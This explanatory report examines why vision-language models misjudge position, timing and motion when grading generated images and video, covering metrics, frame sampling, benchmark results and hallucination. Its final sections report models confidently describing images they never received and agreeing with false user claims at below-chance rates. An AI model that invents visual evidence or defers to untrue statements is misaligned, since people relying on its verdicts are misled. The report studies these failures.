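# Why vision-language models are unreliable judges of spatial and temporal correctness in generated images, animations and video

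## What is being judged, and how is a judge itself tested?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. People first used VLMs to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and developers now also use them as graders. A VLM judge receives a still image, diagram, animation or video made by another system, the generator, along with the request the generator was meant to fulfil. It returns a score, a preference, or a pass or fail.

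The appeal of a VLM judge is mostly practical, because people grade slowly. For *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark of systems that generate driving video, ten annotators spent more than 930 hours in total, at just over two minutes per annotation. A VLM judge can grade thousands of outputs overnight. It also doesn't need a reference, a known-good picture to compare against, which matters because most requests have no single right picture.

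VLM judges are cheap compared with human judges, but they can be slower than small hand-written scoring programs. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores every attempt and the generator learns to produce outputs like those that scored well. On 128 GPUs, 2,200 training steps took 8.3 days with a VLM as the grader and 5.1 days with the scoring programs.

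A clip can be sharp, smooth and pleasant and still show the wrong event. Fine-grained correctness means that specific stated facts about position, size, direction, order or timing are true, regardless of how the clip looks otherwise. Human graders also confuse correctness with appeal, so *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-vision outputs, instructed its raters to judge the criterion in the question rather than which image looked most attractive.

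A single error also matters more for correctness than for quality. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents make videos by writing code. They graded one video of a Super Mario level on 59 checks. If Mario touches the mushroom and does not grow, the whole video fails, even though it passes 98% of its checks.

### Four facts in one sentence

A request for a short animation might read, "The circle moves right until it touches the square; only then does the square turn 90 degrees clockwise." It sets four requirements that an animation can fail separately.

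| Fact | What must hold | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The circle travels right, with no drift up or down | It arrives along a shallow diagonal |
| End position | The circle stops when its right edge meets the square's left edge | It pushes ten pixels into the square |
| Order | The square has not turned at all before contact | It starts turning a fifth of a second early |
| Angle | The square's total turn is 90 degrees clockwise | It turns 90 degrees anticlockwise |

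The angle makes the clip harder to judge than it seems, because a plain square looks the same after a quarter turn in either direction as it did before. A correct clip therefore ends on the same frame as a clip in which the square turned the wrong way or never turned, and the clips differ only in the frames between the first and last.

The facts also depend on each other. If the circle stops five pixels short, contact never happens, so no event can come before or after it.

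The sentence also leaves some points open, such as how close counts as touching and whether the square may wait a second before it turns. A specification, the explicit list of properties that an output must have to count as correct, has to settle such points. *FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) writes its specifications as separate propositions, each with a condition and a time operator, which sets whether the condition must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. "The square stays unturned until the circle touches it" fits that form. *FVScore* allows a tolerance of 0.1 seconds on strict timing and adds propositions that prompts leave out, for example that objects do not vanish halfway through.

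### Code or pixels

Whether a program can test such a list depends on how the generator made the picture. Code-rendered content comes from a program, often written in SVG (a text format that lists shapes and their coordinates) or Manim (a Python library for mathematical animation). Another program can read out the scene state, which is the list of objects with their positions, sizes and motions at each moment. To check that "the circle touches the square", it adds the circle's radius to the x-coordinate of its centre, subtracts the x-coordinate of the square's left edge, and tests whether the result is within half a pixel of zero. *MoVer* (Ma and Agrawala, 2025) tests SVG animations in roughly this way.

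Image and video models usually output only pixels, with no list of the objects shown. Before any rule about a circle can be checked, something has to find the circle in those pixels. This may be an object detector, as in the GenEval benchmark for images, or a VLM, and either can make mistakes at this step.

Content rendered by code is not always checked by code, though. The agents in VibeVideoBench draw every frame with programs but deliver an ordinary video file. Without the source code, what the file shows has to be judged from its pixels, as with any other video. Diao and colleagues use programs to check file properties such as resolution, frame rate and, where the task requires it, audible sound. VLM judges perform the nearly 13,000 checks on what the videos show.

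A deterministic check is a program that tests a stated property and always returns the same verdict for the same input. VLM judges do not reliably return the same verdict, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. When Xu and colleagues reran six VLM judges on the same videos at that setting, between 55% and 93% of the scores changed, while none of the scoring programs' scores did. The shifts were limited, with each judge's largest falling between 0.09 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, however, because a program with the wrong tolerance will make the same error every time.

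### Forms of judging

In single-answer scoring, the judge grades one output on its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early test of vision-language models as judges, used a scale from 1 to 5, and several of the models gave nearly everything about a 4. The persistent weakness of this method is that no external standard defines what each score means.

Pairwise comparison avoids the scale: the judge says which of two outputs is better, usually with a tie allowed. *GenArena* (2026) found that the same models judge more accurately this way than by single scores, for image generation, image editing and video alike. The order of presentation can sway the choice, so careful set-ups ask twice. In *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), a system for ranking video generators, each judge gets eight frames from each video and sees every pair in both orders. A preference that flips with the order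 counts for less in the ranking. What a comparison cannot deliver is a certificate. If the square turns too early in both animations, the judge may still name a winner. (Batch ranking extends the idea to a whole set of outputs, which the judge puts in order from best to worst.)

Reference-guided scoring gives the judge a known-good output to compare with the candidate. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, point out that good references are hard to find for open-ended tasks. A correct animation may also fail to match the reference frame for frame because its circle is blue or it runs more slowly, and the judge has to recognize that neither difference matters.

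One more form splits the request into questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, made it popular for images. It works in steps:

1. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt. For "a photo of three dogs" these are *photo*, *three* and *dogs*.
2. For each element it writes two questions, one whose answer should be "yes" ("are there three dogs?") and one with several choices ("how many dogs are there?").
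3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program throws out those on which the two models disagree.
4. A model that can see the image answers the remaining questions. The image's score is the share of answers that match the expected ones.

On 800 images, TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human grades. CLIPScore, the common measure at the time, which reduces the match between image and text to one similarity number, reached 0.33. The models in TIFA are now old, but most checklist graders still use its approach.

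Splitting the request into separate questions shows which fact failed, but the model still has to see the events correctly to answer them. "Did the square start turning before the circle touched it?" is as hard for a model on its own as it was inside the longer request. Averaging the answers can also hide an error that makes the whole animation wrong. An animation with the right direction, end position and angle but the wrong order would score 0.75 on four questions.

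### How to test a judge

The oldest test of a judge is to have it grade the same outputs as human graders and count how often they agree. This suits questions of taste, where people are the standard by definition. It is less reliable for exact facts, because people miss things and disagree. Xu and colleagues collected ten independent annotations for each pair of videos and estimated that human graders reach an agreement of only 0.77 by their measure. When a judge scores below 1 on such a test, either the judge or the people may be wrong.

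Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a known fault in a good output and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. Khan and colleagues built more than 4,000 such cases across 40 kinds of fault, some in text answers about images and some in generated images. Human reviewers kept a fault only if it was subtle but deserved a lower score.

The definition of a miss depends on the form of judging. In single-answer scoring, the judge misses a fault if it gives the faulty version the same score as the good one. In a pairwise comparison, it misses the fault if it does not pick the good version outright. When it has a reference, it misses the fault if it gives the faulty version full marks.

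The reviewers also keep a separate set of harmless edits, which change the output but should not change the score. If a judge's scores vary from run to run, some will change by chance after a planted error, and only the harmless edits show how much of the change is noise.

A stricter design uses matched pairs whose correct answers come from a simulator rather than human opinion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, work with a small simulated grid world in which an agent opens doors and avoids hazards. A planning program first produces a successful run. The experimenters then alter one local thing in the world and replay the same actions, so that the run fails. The simulator confirms both outcomes, and a good judge accepts the first run and rejects the second. The same method suits code-rendered animation, where changing the start of the square's turn from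 2.0 seconds to 1.8 in the source produces a pair that differs in exactly one fact.

### What the numbers mean

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of faulty outputs that it fails. If a judge passes 90 of 100 correct versions of the circle-and-square animation and fails 40 of 100 faulty ones, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.40.

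Sensitivity and specificity are each of little use alone. A judge that passes every output has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and if nine in ten outputs are correct, its overall accuracy is still 90%. A judge that always gives the same verdict is also perfectly stable, which can be mistaken for reliability. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether the frames came as one storyboard or as separate images, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs.

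*AUC* applies when the judge gives scores and nobody has fixed a pass mark. It is the chance that a random good output scores above a random bad one, with ties counting half. Suppose three good animations score 9, 7 and 5, and three bad ones score 8, 4 and 3. The good animation scores higher in seven of the nine good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge can have a high AUC and still pass many faulty outputs if the pass mark is too low.

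*Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree, most often orderings of whole generators. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a judge ranks five generators in the same order as people do but swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

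A high ρ is weak evidence that a judge's individual verdicts are reliable. Diao and colleagues compared nine systems and found ρ = 0.98 between their judges' ranking and people's, with only the last two places swapped. On individual pairs of videos, the same judges agreed with people 73% of the time. Both results can hold because a system's rank depends on an average over many videos, in which errors that do not favour one system largely cancel.

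*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two graders agree, corrected for chance. Two graders who both pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, whether or not they can tell good from bad. Kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes things. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

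Suppose two graders look at 100 animations. Both pass 90, both fail 2, and each passes four of the remaining 8 that the other fails. They agree on 92%. But each passes 94% of the animations, so they would agree on about 89% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.29. If they had both passed 46 and both failed 46, with the other 8 split the same way, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

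Real judges show the same gap. Two of the judge panels in VibeVideoBench agreed on 94.6% of individual checks, with a kappa of 0.54. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 88%, which is so high because most checks pass. Most checks usually pass when generators are good and faults are rare, and that is when raw agreement most overstates a judge's reliability.

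## Why do vision-language models misread positions, timing and motion?

When a VLM judges a clip, software selects some of the frames and shrinks them, an encoder converts the shrunken frames into lists of numbers, and a language model answers from those numbers. Each conversion loses detail. Most of this loss is harmless if the question is whether the clip shows a circle and a square, but it matters a great deal if the question is whether they touch.

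*SpatialBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout of a vision-language model as an image encoder, a language model, and an interface that connects them. The interface converts the encoder's numbers into the form in which the language model receives words.

### How a frame becomes numbers

Larger images take more computation to process, and many encoders limit how many pixels they accept, so software usually scales large frames down. Suppose the circle in the running example stops 4 pixels short of the square in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. If the software scales the frame to 768 pixels wide, the gap shrinks to 4 × 768/1920 = 1.6 pixels. Each new pixel blends the old ones it replaces, so the gap may become one white column beside a tinted one, or two tinted columns with no pure white between the shapes. A program that reads the coordinates from the source code would still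 find a gap of exactly 4 pixels, eight times its half-pixel tolerance.

The encoder then cuts the frame into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. With 16-pixel patches, a 768 by 432 frame has 48 × 27 = 1,296 patches, each covering 40 by 40 pixels of the original. The gap is a tenth of a patch wide. Each patch carries a code for its position in the frame, but that code doesn't specify where an edge lies within the patch.

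A video with more than a thousand patches per frame contains a lot of data, so many models merge patches before passing them to the language model. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 lets developers choose how many visual tokens to use for a picture. Each visual token is a list of numbers that represents one region. According to NVIDIA, which hosts the model for developers, the settings run from 70 to 1,120 tokens. NVIDIA recommends the low settings for video when speed and a large number of frames matter more, and the high ones for reading small text. If 1,120 tokens divide a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels evenly, each covers about 43 by 43 pixels. With 70 tokens, each covers about 172 by 172 pixels and might contain the whole circle, which makes the low setting a poor choice for checking whether two shapes touch.

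A token can hold thousands of numbers, so in principle it could still record a gap of 1.6 pixels. Whether it does depends on the encoder's training. Developers commonly train encoders to match pictures with their captions. The caption "a red circle next to a blue square" fits equally well whether the gap is 4 pixels, 40 pixels or zero, so this training doesn't reward the encoder for recording the gap's size.

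Charts make this kind of loss easy to measure because every bar and point has a known value. The experiments in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) included tasks as simple as reading one value off a chart, which people do almost perfectly. For one chart, Grok-3 answered 0.411 all ten times when the correct value was 0.763, so averaging repeated answers would not have reduced the error.

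SpatialBench shows a similar weakness in real scenes. It uses 117 first-person videos filmed for the benchmark, with sizes and distances measured by laser scanner. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of any model tested, 75.8 out of 100, but scored only 55.6 on questions about counts, sizes and distances. People also did worse on these questions, scoring 77.8 compared with 96.4 overall, so part of the difficulty is measuring by eye.

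Cropping can avoid the loss from resizing. If the judge receives a crop 400 pixels wide around the point of contact, the image doesn't have to be shrunk and the gap stays 4 pixels wide. But a person or program first has to locate that point.

### How a clip becomes a few frames

Before resizing a video's frames, software chooses which ones to keep. NVIDIA gives Gemma 4's limit as 60 seconds of video at one frame per second. Other set-ups pass the model a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, however long the clip is. RAVEN-Eval, for example, passes eight.

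If a judge sees a six-second version of the running example as eight frames, the frames are 0.75 seconds apart. In the faulty clip, the square starts to turn 0.2 seconds before the circle reaches it. Only a frame from those 0.2 seconds shows the fault directly, because the square is still before then and the circle has arrived afterward. If the interval falls at a random point relative to the frames, the chance that a frame lands in it is 0.2/0.75, or about 27%. The judge therefore misses it about 73% of the time, however well it reads each frame. At one frame per second, it would miss it 80% of the time.

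The judge may miss the overlap even in a frame that captures it, because it has to notice both a small tilt and a small gap. If the quarter turn takes one second at a steady speed, a frame from the middle of the overlap shows the square tilted by 9 degrees. The circle still has a tenth of a second to travel, which at 300 pixels per second is 30 pixels, or 12 after resizing.

The judge could sometimes work out the fault from later frames. If it knew the speed of the turn and the exact angle in one frame, it could calculate when the turn began. But the resizing and the patches have already blurred the precise angles and positions that this calculation needs.

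The direction of the turn is even harder to judge. A plain square turned 30 degrees clockwise looks exactly like one turned 60 degrees anticlockwise. If frames are sampled every 0.75 seconds, two of them fall within a one-second turn only a third of the time. Otherwise only one does, and a single frame is not enough to determine the direction without the turn's start time and speed.

Sampling more frames would help, but on a fixed token budget it means seeing each frame in less detail. To be sure of catching any 0.2-second overlap, the software has to take a frame at least every 0.2 seconds, which means 30 frames for this six-second clip. At 1,120 tokens each, the frames use 33,600 visual tokens, even though the animation is very simple. At 70 tokens each, they use only 2,100, but the judge is again limited to regions 172 pixels wide.

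### What is left for the language model

The language model receives the tokens of all the frames in one long row, along with the question. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time Blindness* that current systems typically extract each frame's features separately and only then combine them over time. In such a system, the circle's motion exists only as a difference between the numbers for one frame and the numbers for the next, and the later stages have to find that difference.

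Large movements are fairly easy to detect because a circle that travels at 300 pixels per second appears in different patches from one frame to the next. Slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose the circle should move horizontally to the right but sinks by 20 pixels on the way. In the resized frame it sinks by 8 pixels, half the height of a patch, so it may start and end in the same row of patches. The circle still moves right, as requested, and the error appears as a slight change in the contents of a few patches.

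Questions of order also require several readings. To decide whether the square turned too early, a judge must find the earliest frame in which the square is tilted and check whether the circle has reached the square in that frame. A short program with access to the scene state can do this by comparing two times. A language model has to work from approximate positions and angles, and a mistake in either can reverse the verdict.

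### Shapes that exist only in motion

Frame sampling is only part of the problem. Raising the frame rate did not solve it on SpookyBench, a benchmark built by Upadhyay and colleagues.

Any single frame of its 451 videos looks like random black and white speckle. In the videos with words and objects, the speckle inside a hidden mask of the shape drifts one way and the speckle outside it drifts the opposite way, so a person sees the shape only while the video plays. Another 57 videos hide whole moving scenes. Software first turned each original video into a depth map, which shows distance as brightness. The speckle moves where the depth map is bright, usually on foreground objects, and stays still elsewhere.

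Six people each watched all the videos and identified about 98% of the contents. Every model scored 0%, including the newest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, both from 2025. The prompts included the fact that the content was visible only in the changes over time, and a longer version added step-by-step instructions for finding it, but neither helped. Some Qwen models answered "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

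Upadhyay and colleagues then tested several possible explanations for the models' 0% scores. Three people watched 120 of the videos at different frame rates, and their accuracy fell from 95.6% at 30 frames per second to 59.4% at 10 and 0% at 1. GPT-4o and three Qwen models scored 0% at every rate tested across the same range, so low frame rates alone do not explain their scores. A lack of training on such videos does not explain the result either, because two models in the supplement to *Time Blindness* still scored 0% after training on up to 1,100 of them.

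The models did much better when the researchers drew the borders between differently moving regions onto the speckle. A standard optical-flow program, which estimates how each part of a picture moves between frames, located these borders. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 51.5%. GPT-4o scored 83.3% on object shapes but only 3.5% on the moving scenes, where the borders break up into fragments.

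Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models have no internal mechanism for extracting motion. The border experiment supports this conclusion, because it shows that the motion is in the file, that an old algorithm can compute it, and that the models can often read the result when it is presented as a drawing. But the experiment does not rule out resizing as a contributing cause. The speckles are only one to three pixels wide in frames of 960 by 540 pixels, and any model that shrinks those frames will blend neighbouring speckles into grey before its encoder processes them. Resizing may also have affected another test in the paper, in which two visual encoders trained only to detect whether a video hid anything scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The encoders received clips of 256 by 256 pixels. If the software scaled whole frames to that size, even the widest speckles ended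 up less than a pixel across.

The models' 0% scores on SpookyBench are weaker evidence about any model whose video service keeps only one frame per second, because people score 0% at that rate too. The scores also don't measure how often models misjudge ordinary animation, where the circle is visible in every frame. SpookyBench isolates one ability, which the models of 2025 lacked under the test's conditions.

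On less extreme videos, training can make a model use the order of frames. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on pairs of videos whose differences change the correct answer. On DyBench, a benchmark that also uses pairs and scores them by a strict rule, the model scored 58.1% with 32 frames in the right order. Its score fell to 13.2%, about the level of guessing, when the same frames were shuffled, and to 7.4% with only one frame. So the model relied on the sequence rather than on a telling object in a single frame.

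A model can answer many apparently temporal questions from one well-chosen frame, so any video test is worth checking with single frames and shuffled frames. *TimeBlind* (2026) pairs videos that match in their static content but differ in what happens over time. GPT-5 got 4.5% on its strictest measure from a single frame and 3.0% from shuffled frames, and its accuracy on individual questions stayed near chance, so scores on such a test do reflect something about timing. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), models struggled to name even a plain pan or zoom in synthetic clips of a static scene.

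### Copying an animation from its video

In *Animation2Code*, Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) used material much closer than speckle to the animations that a judge normally grades. They recorded videos of 1,069 web animations from CodePen, a site where programmers share small pieces of web code. A model then had to write code that reproduces each video. This tests more than a question would, because the code has to specify the speed, path and starting time of everything that moves.

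A program renders the model's code and compares the two videos on appearance and timing. For the appearance score, it lines the frames up in time before comparing them, so a difference in speed has little effect. For the timing score, it tracks points on the moving parts through both videos. At each step, it averages the ratio of the slower speed to the faster with a direction score that runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. A point that moves in the right direction at half the right speed gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and one that moves in the opposite direction at the right speed gets (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The program matches every point with its best counterpart in the other video and averages the results.

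These are the scores from June 2026 for models that received two frames per second as separate images:

| Model | Appearance | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Higher frame rates barely changed the timing scores. When Ji and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash video at 0.5 to 24 frames per second, its timing score rose by at most 0.04, to 0.32 at 16 frames per second. At that rate an overlap of 0.2 seconds would contain at least three frames, so sampling can no longer be the main obstacle. Qwen3-VL-8B showed no clear trend, and training it on the animations did not raise its timing score. Letting it compare its own result with the original and revise the code three times raised the score from 0.23 to 0.28.

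The two columns use different measures, so a model that scores 0.84 on appearance and 0.29 on timing is not three times as good at appearance. The timing score is also noisy, because the point-tracking software was trained on natural video and can lose small or fast graphics. More fundamentally, a model might read the timing correctly but score low because it fails to express it in code, whereas a judge only has to read the timing.

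Some of the evidence does not depend on the timing formula. In one example with circling three-dimensional balls, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all reproduced the circling but put the balls on the wrong paths. Human raters who compared the models' copies also found that the better-looking copy did not consistently have the better motion. The raters agreed less about timing than about appearance, scoring 0.73 and 0.81 respectively on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa.

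Ji and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a VLM judge, with the same instructions as the human raters. A formula that combined the appearance and timing scores predicted the raters' choices on timing, appearance and overall quality better than Gemini did, even though Gemini could look at the videos directly. The formula had an advantage, however, because the researchers had fitted it to half of the human choices.

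### Questions about generated video

Models' failures look less severe when they answer direct questions than when they write code. *VGenST-Bench* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used video generators to produce 1,200 clips, had human reviewers check them, and asked 15 models multiple-choice questions about them. Each model received eight evenly spaced frames per clip, as in the worked example. It got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under every rotation of the options, which removes most of the benefit of guessing.

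In May 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 85.9%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 82.7%. Ten people averaged 99.0%. Sampling may account for part of the difference, because eight frames may not contain everything that happens in a clip.

Averages like these hide large differences between kinds of question. GPT-5.4 mini scored 90.2% on recognizing objects, their attributes and their place in the frame, but 65.3% on questions that combine frames, such as the order of events, the number of objects or the movement of the camera. On questions that require taking another viewpoint, making a prediction or reasoning about a hypothetical, it scored 36.4%, compared with 97.9% for people. Two stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, both scored about 71% on clips where the viewer has to keep track of a changing quantity, while people made no mistakes.

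A model that describes every frame well may still get the event wrong. If a judge's written explanation mentions the right colours and objects, that is not evidence that it has the order of events right.

Park and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of these", and accuracy fell sharply for every model. The models tended to pick the most plausible wrong answer, as if they were choosing the best option rather than checking each one against the video. A model judging a video faces much the same problem when a form asks which of several events happened first and none of them happened.

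In one VGenST-Bench failure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made its mistake after describing the clip correctly. The model had to work out where the camera had started. Its written reasoning gave the right opening view, leftward camera turn and final view, but the last step placed the starting point behind and to the right instead of behind and to the left.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

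Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has brought large gains in mathematics and logic. But it is doubtful that reasoning this way helps a judge with spatial questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen models on thirteen sets of questions about position, depth, viewpoint and change over time. Asking for step-by-step answers instead of direct ones lowered accuracy by about 3% on average.

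The effect varied by test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 83.8% to 76.1% on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, and from 69.0% to 63.1% on RealWorldQA, which uses pictures of everyday scenes. It improved slightly, from 55.4% to 57.1%, on 3DSRBench, another test of three-dimensional relations.

The comparison also included eight models built by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about pictures. Seven scored below the original model, including two trained specifically for spatial reasoning. Six of the eight scored 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points higher when prompted to skip the reasoning. Another, GThinker, scored 23 points lower without reasoning, mostly because it could not keep to the direct-answer format and produced garbled output.

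Step-by-step reasoning changed the scores of OpenAI's models only slightly. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with it and 69.7% without, GPT-5 nano scored 60.6% with it and 61.9% without, and GPT-4o gained half a point. GPT-5 can reason internally, so it may still reason when asked for a direct answer. This evidence suggests that asking a strong commercial model to reason step by step makes little difference to how well it judges.

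Reasoning may hurt because it leads models to describe things that are not in the image. Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain grey rectangle and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43.4% of the time when it reasoned first. Among the eight reasoning models, the best chose it 47.7% of the time and the worst 5.6%. One of these eight, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey rectangle, gave coordinates for it, and concluded that the cave was below the trees.

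Caves are usually below trees, and the model apparently relied on the text it had written instead of the picture. The more it writes, the more chances there are for this to happen. GPT-5 mini writes about 350 characters per answer, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models suffer less from this problem because they write less, but say this is a guess because OpenAI does not publish how it trains its models.

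### Scores from late 2026

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest. The newest models are clearly better on still pictures. Chartography, a test from the data company Surge AI, uses questions that professionals wrote about the specialized charts they use at work. The questions require a model to estimate unlabelled values, trace overlapping lines and interpret complicated shapes. The best model scored 45% when Surge AI introduced the test.

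By November 2026 that had changed a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores of 73.4% for that model, 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra, all without tools. The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, had scored 44.8%. Surge AI's own leaderboard in late 2026 also gives GPT-6 Astra 71%, and lists another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 71.6%. Even the best of these models still gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Scores on Chartography also depend on knowing how professionals draw and read charts, so the gain may not come entirely from sharper perception, but a model can't score well without reading positions fairly accurately.

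Vision-language models are worse at counting and locating objects than at naming them. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, tests models on real-world pictures with known answers. In October 2026, the median score across 63 models was 84.4% for identifying things, 63.5% for counting them and 54.4% for object detection (marking where each object is). Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5* page ranks that model, an earlier relative of Fable 5.2, first in identification but 32nd in counting. In June 2026, Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* reported results on a smaller and different set of tasks: 14 out of 14 for understanding objects, 15 out of 19 for spatial questions and 3 out of 10 for counting. Those samples are tiny, but the model again did better at recognizing objects than at counting them.

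For timing and motion, no scores for Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on SpookyBench, Animation2Code or VGenST-Bench seem to have appeared as of early December 2026. These models may have improved at timing as much as they have at charts, or hardly at all. The effect of sampling does not depend on the model, so it is easier to predict. A judge that receives eight frames of the six-second clip will still get no frame from the overlap about 73% of the time.

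## Why do models report things that the picture does not show?

If a judge gets no frame from the 0.2 seconds in which the square turns too early, and can answer only pass or fail, it has to base its verdict on something other than the video. Usually it relies on an expectation, drawn from what tends to happen in similar clips or from what the accompanying text suggests. If it then writes that the circle touched the square before the turn began, it has hallucinated, meaning that it has reported something its visual input does not show.

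Relying on expectation is sometimes reasonable. Suppose nine in ten of a generator's clips are correct, and the judge sees a type of blurred frame that is twice as common in faulty clips as in correct ones. The odds that the clip is correct fall from 9:1 to 9:2, which is still 82%, so even an ideal judge would pass it. If such a frame were 100 times as common in faulty clips, the odds would be 9:100 and the ideal judge would fail it. Vision-language models don't explicitly do this arithmetic, but they can go wrong by failing to extract strong evidence from the video or by giving it too little weight.

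### From invented objects to invented pictures

Early tests checked whether models reported objects that were not in the picture. POPE (2023) asks yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object. *ESC* (2026) explains that the hardest questions ask about absent objects that often appear with the ones shown, such as a fork when the photograph shows a plate. HallusionBench (2024) uses groups of related questions to separate answers based on the picture from answers based on general knowledge. According to *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), GPT-4V got 31% of the question pairs right, and every other model in the original test scored below 16%.

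Newer models still report things that the picture does not show. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, paired ordinary pictures with altered ones that break a familiar rule, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts stated the usual case before asking about the picture, so these scores reflect a deliberate stress test rather than everyday use.

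Sun and colleagues also gave the models crops and enlarged views of the altered part. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. So even when a crop preserves a small gap, the model may still answer from patterns it learned in training.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

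In automatic grading, a judge may return a detailed assessment of a video that failed to upload. High scores on visual benchmarks don't rule this out, because four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks without the images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that answering without an image leaves a recoverable trace in a model's internal activity, which might help software detect the problem.

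### Five tests in which the expected answer is wrong

On most videos, the expected answer and the visible answer are the same, so a correct reply doesn't show whether the model relied on its expectations or on the video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* introduces REVEAL, a benchmark that tests models where the two answers conflict. Its five tests, called probes, cover 12 models from 2025 or earlier, though not every model took every probe.

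1. **Camera motion.** The model names a pan, tilt or zoom from six options.
2. **Cross-frame integration.** Software replaces each frame with four copies, each of which shows about 19% of the picture as thin vertical strips on black. Someone watching the video can put the strips together.
3. **False statements by the user.** The prompt contains a claim such as "I'm a video expert and observed this", followed by something untrue, and the model has to say whether it is true.
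4. **Language-only shortcuts.** The prompt describes a familiar procedure, such as a recipe, while the video shows the steps in a different order, an unrelated scene or nothing but black frames.
5. **Temporal expectation.** The video runs backwards, lacks a step, or contains shuffled frames and other disturbances.

| Measure | Chance | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
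| Camera motion named correctly | 16.7% | 98% | 24.3% | 13.7–21.3% |
| Correct answers that survive the strips | – | 97% | 11% | 35% (GPT-5-nano) |
| False statements rejected | 50% | 89.6% | 78.9% | 25.5–48.1% |
| Blank video recognized as blank | – | 100% | 9.3% | 14.2–56.8% |
| Reordered steps read correctly | – | 94.9% | 69.1% | 13.6–24.5% |
| Disturbances in time noticed | – | 97% | 30.6% | 1.7–15.7% |

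The human scores come from smaller samples of similar material, some with only 25 or 50 items. The differences between human and model scores are mostly too large for that to matter.

Ten of the eleven models tested on false statements scored below chance. Poor perception alone would lower a model's accuracy only to about 50%, so these models must have been biased toward agreeing. But the probe has no matching set of true statements, so we can't tell whether the models were deferring to the user or tend to answer "yes" in general.

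The models rank differently on blank videos than on reordered ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the best at reading the reordered steps, yet it recognized a ten-second blank video only 9.3% of the time and a 45-second one 1% of the time. GPT-5-nano did much better than Gemini on blank videos but much worse on reordered ones. A model can therefore use a video's content fairly well and still invent an answer when the video is blank. Across the reordered, unrelated and blank videos, 56% to 70% of the models' errors were the answer that the usual procedure would suggest, compared with 2.6% of people's errors.

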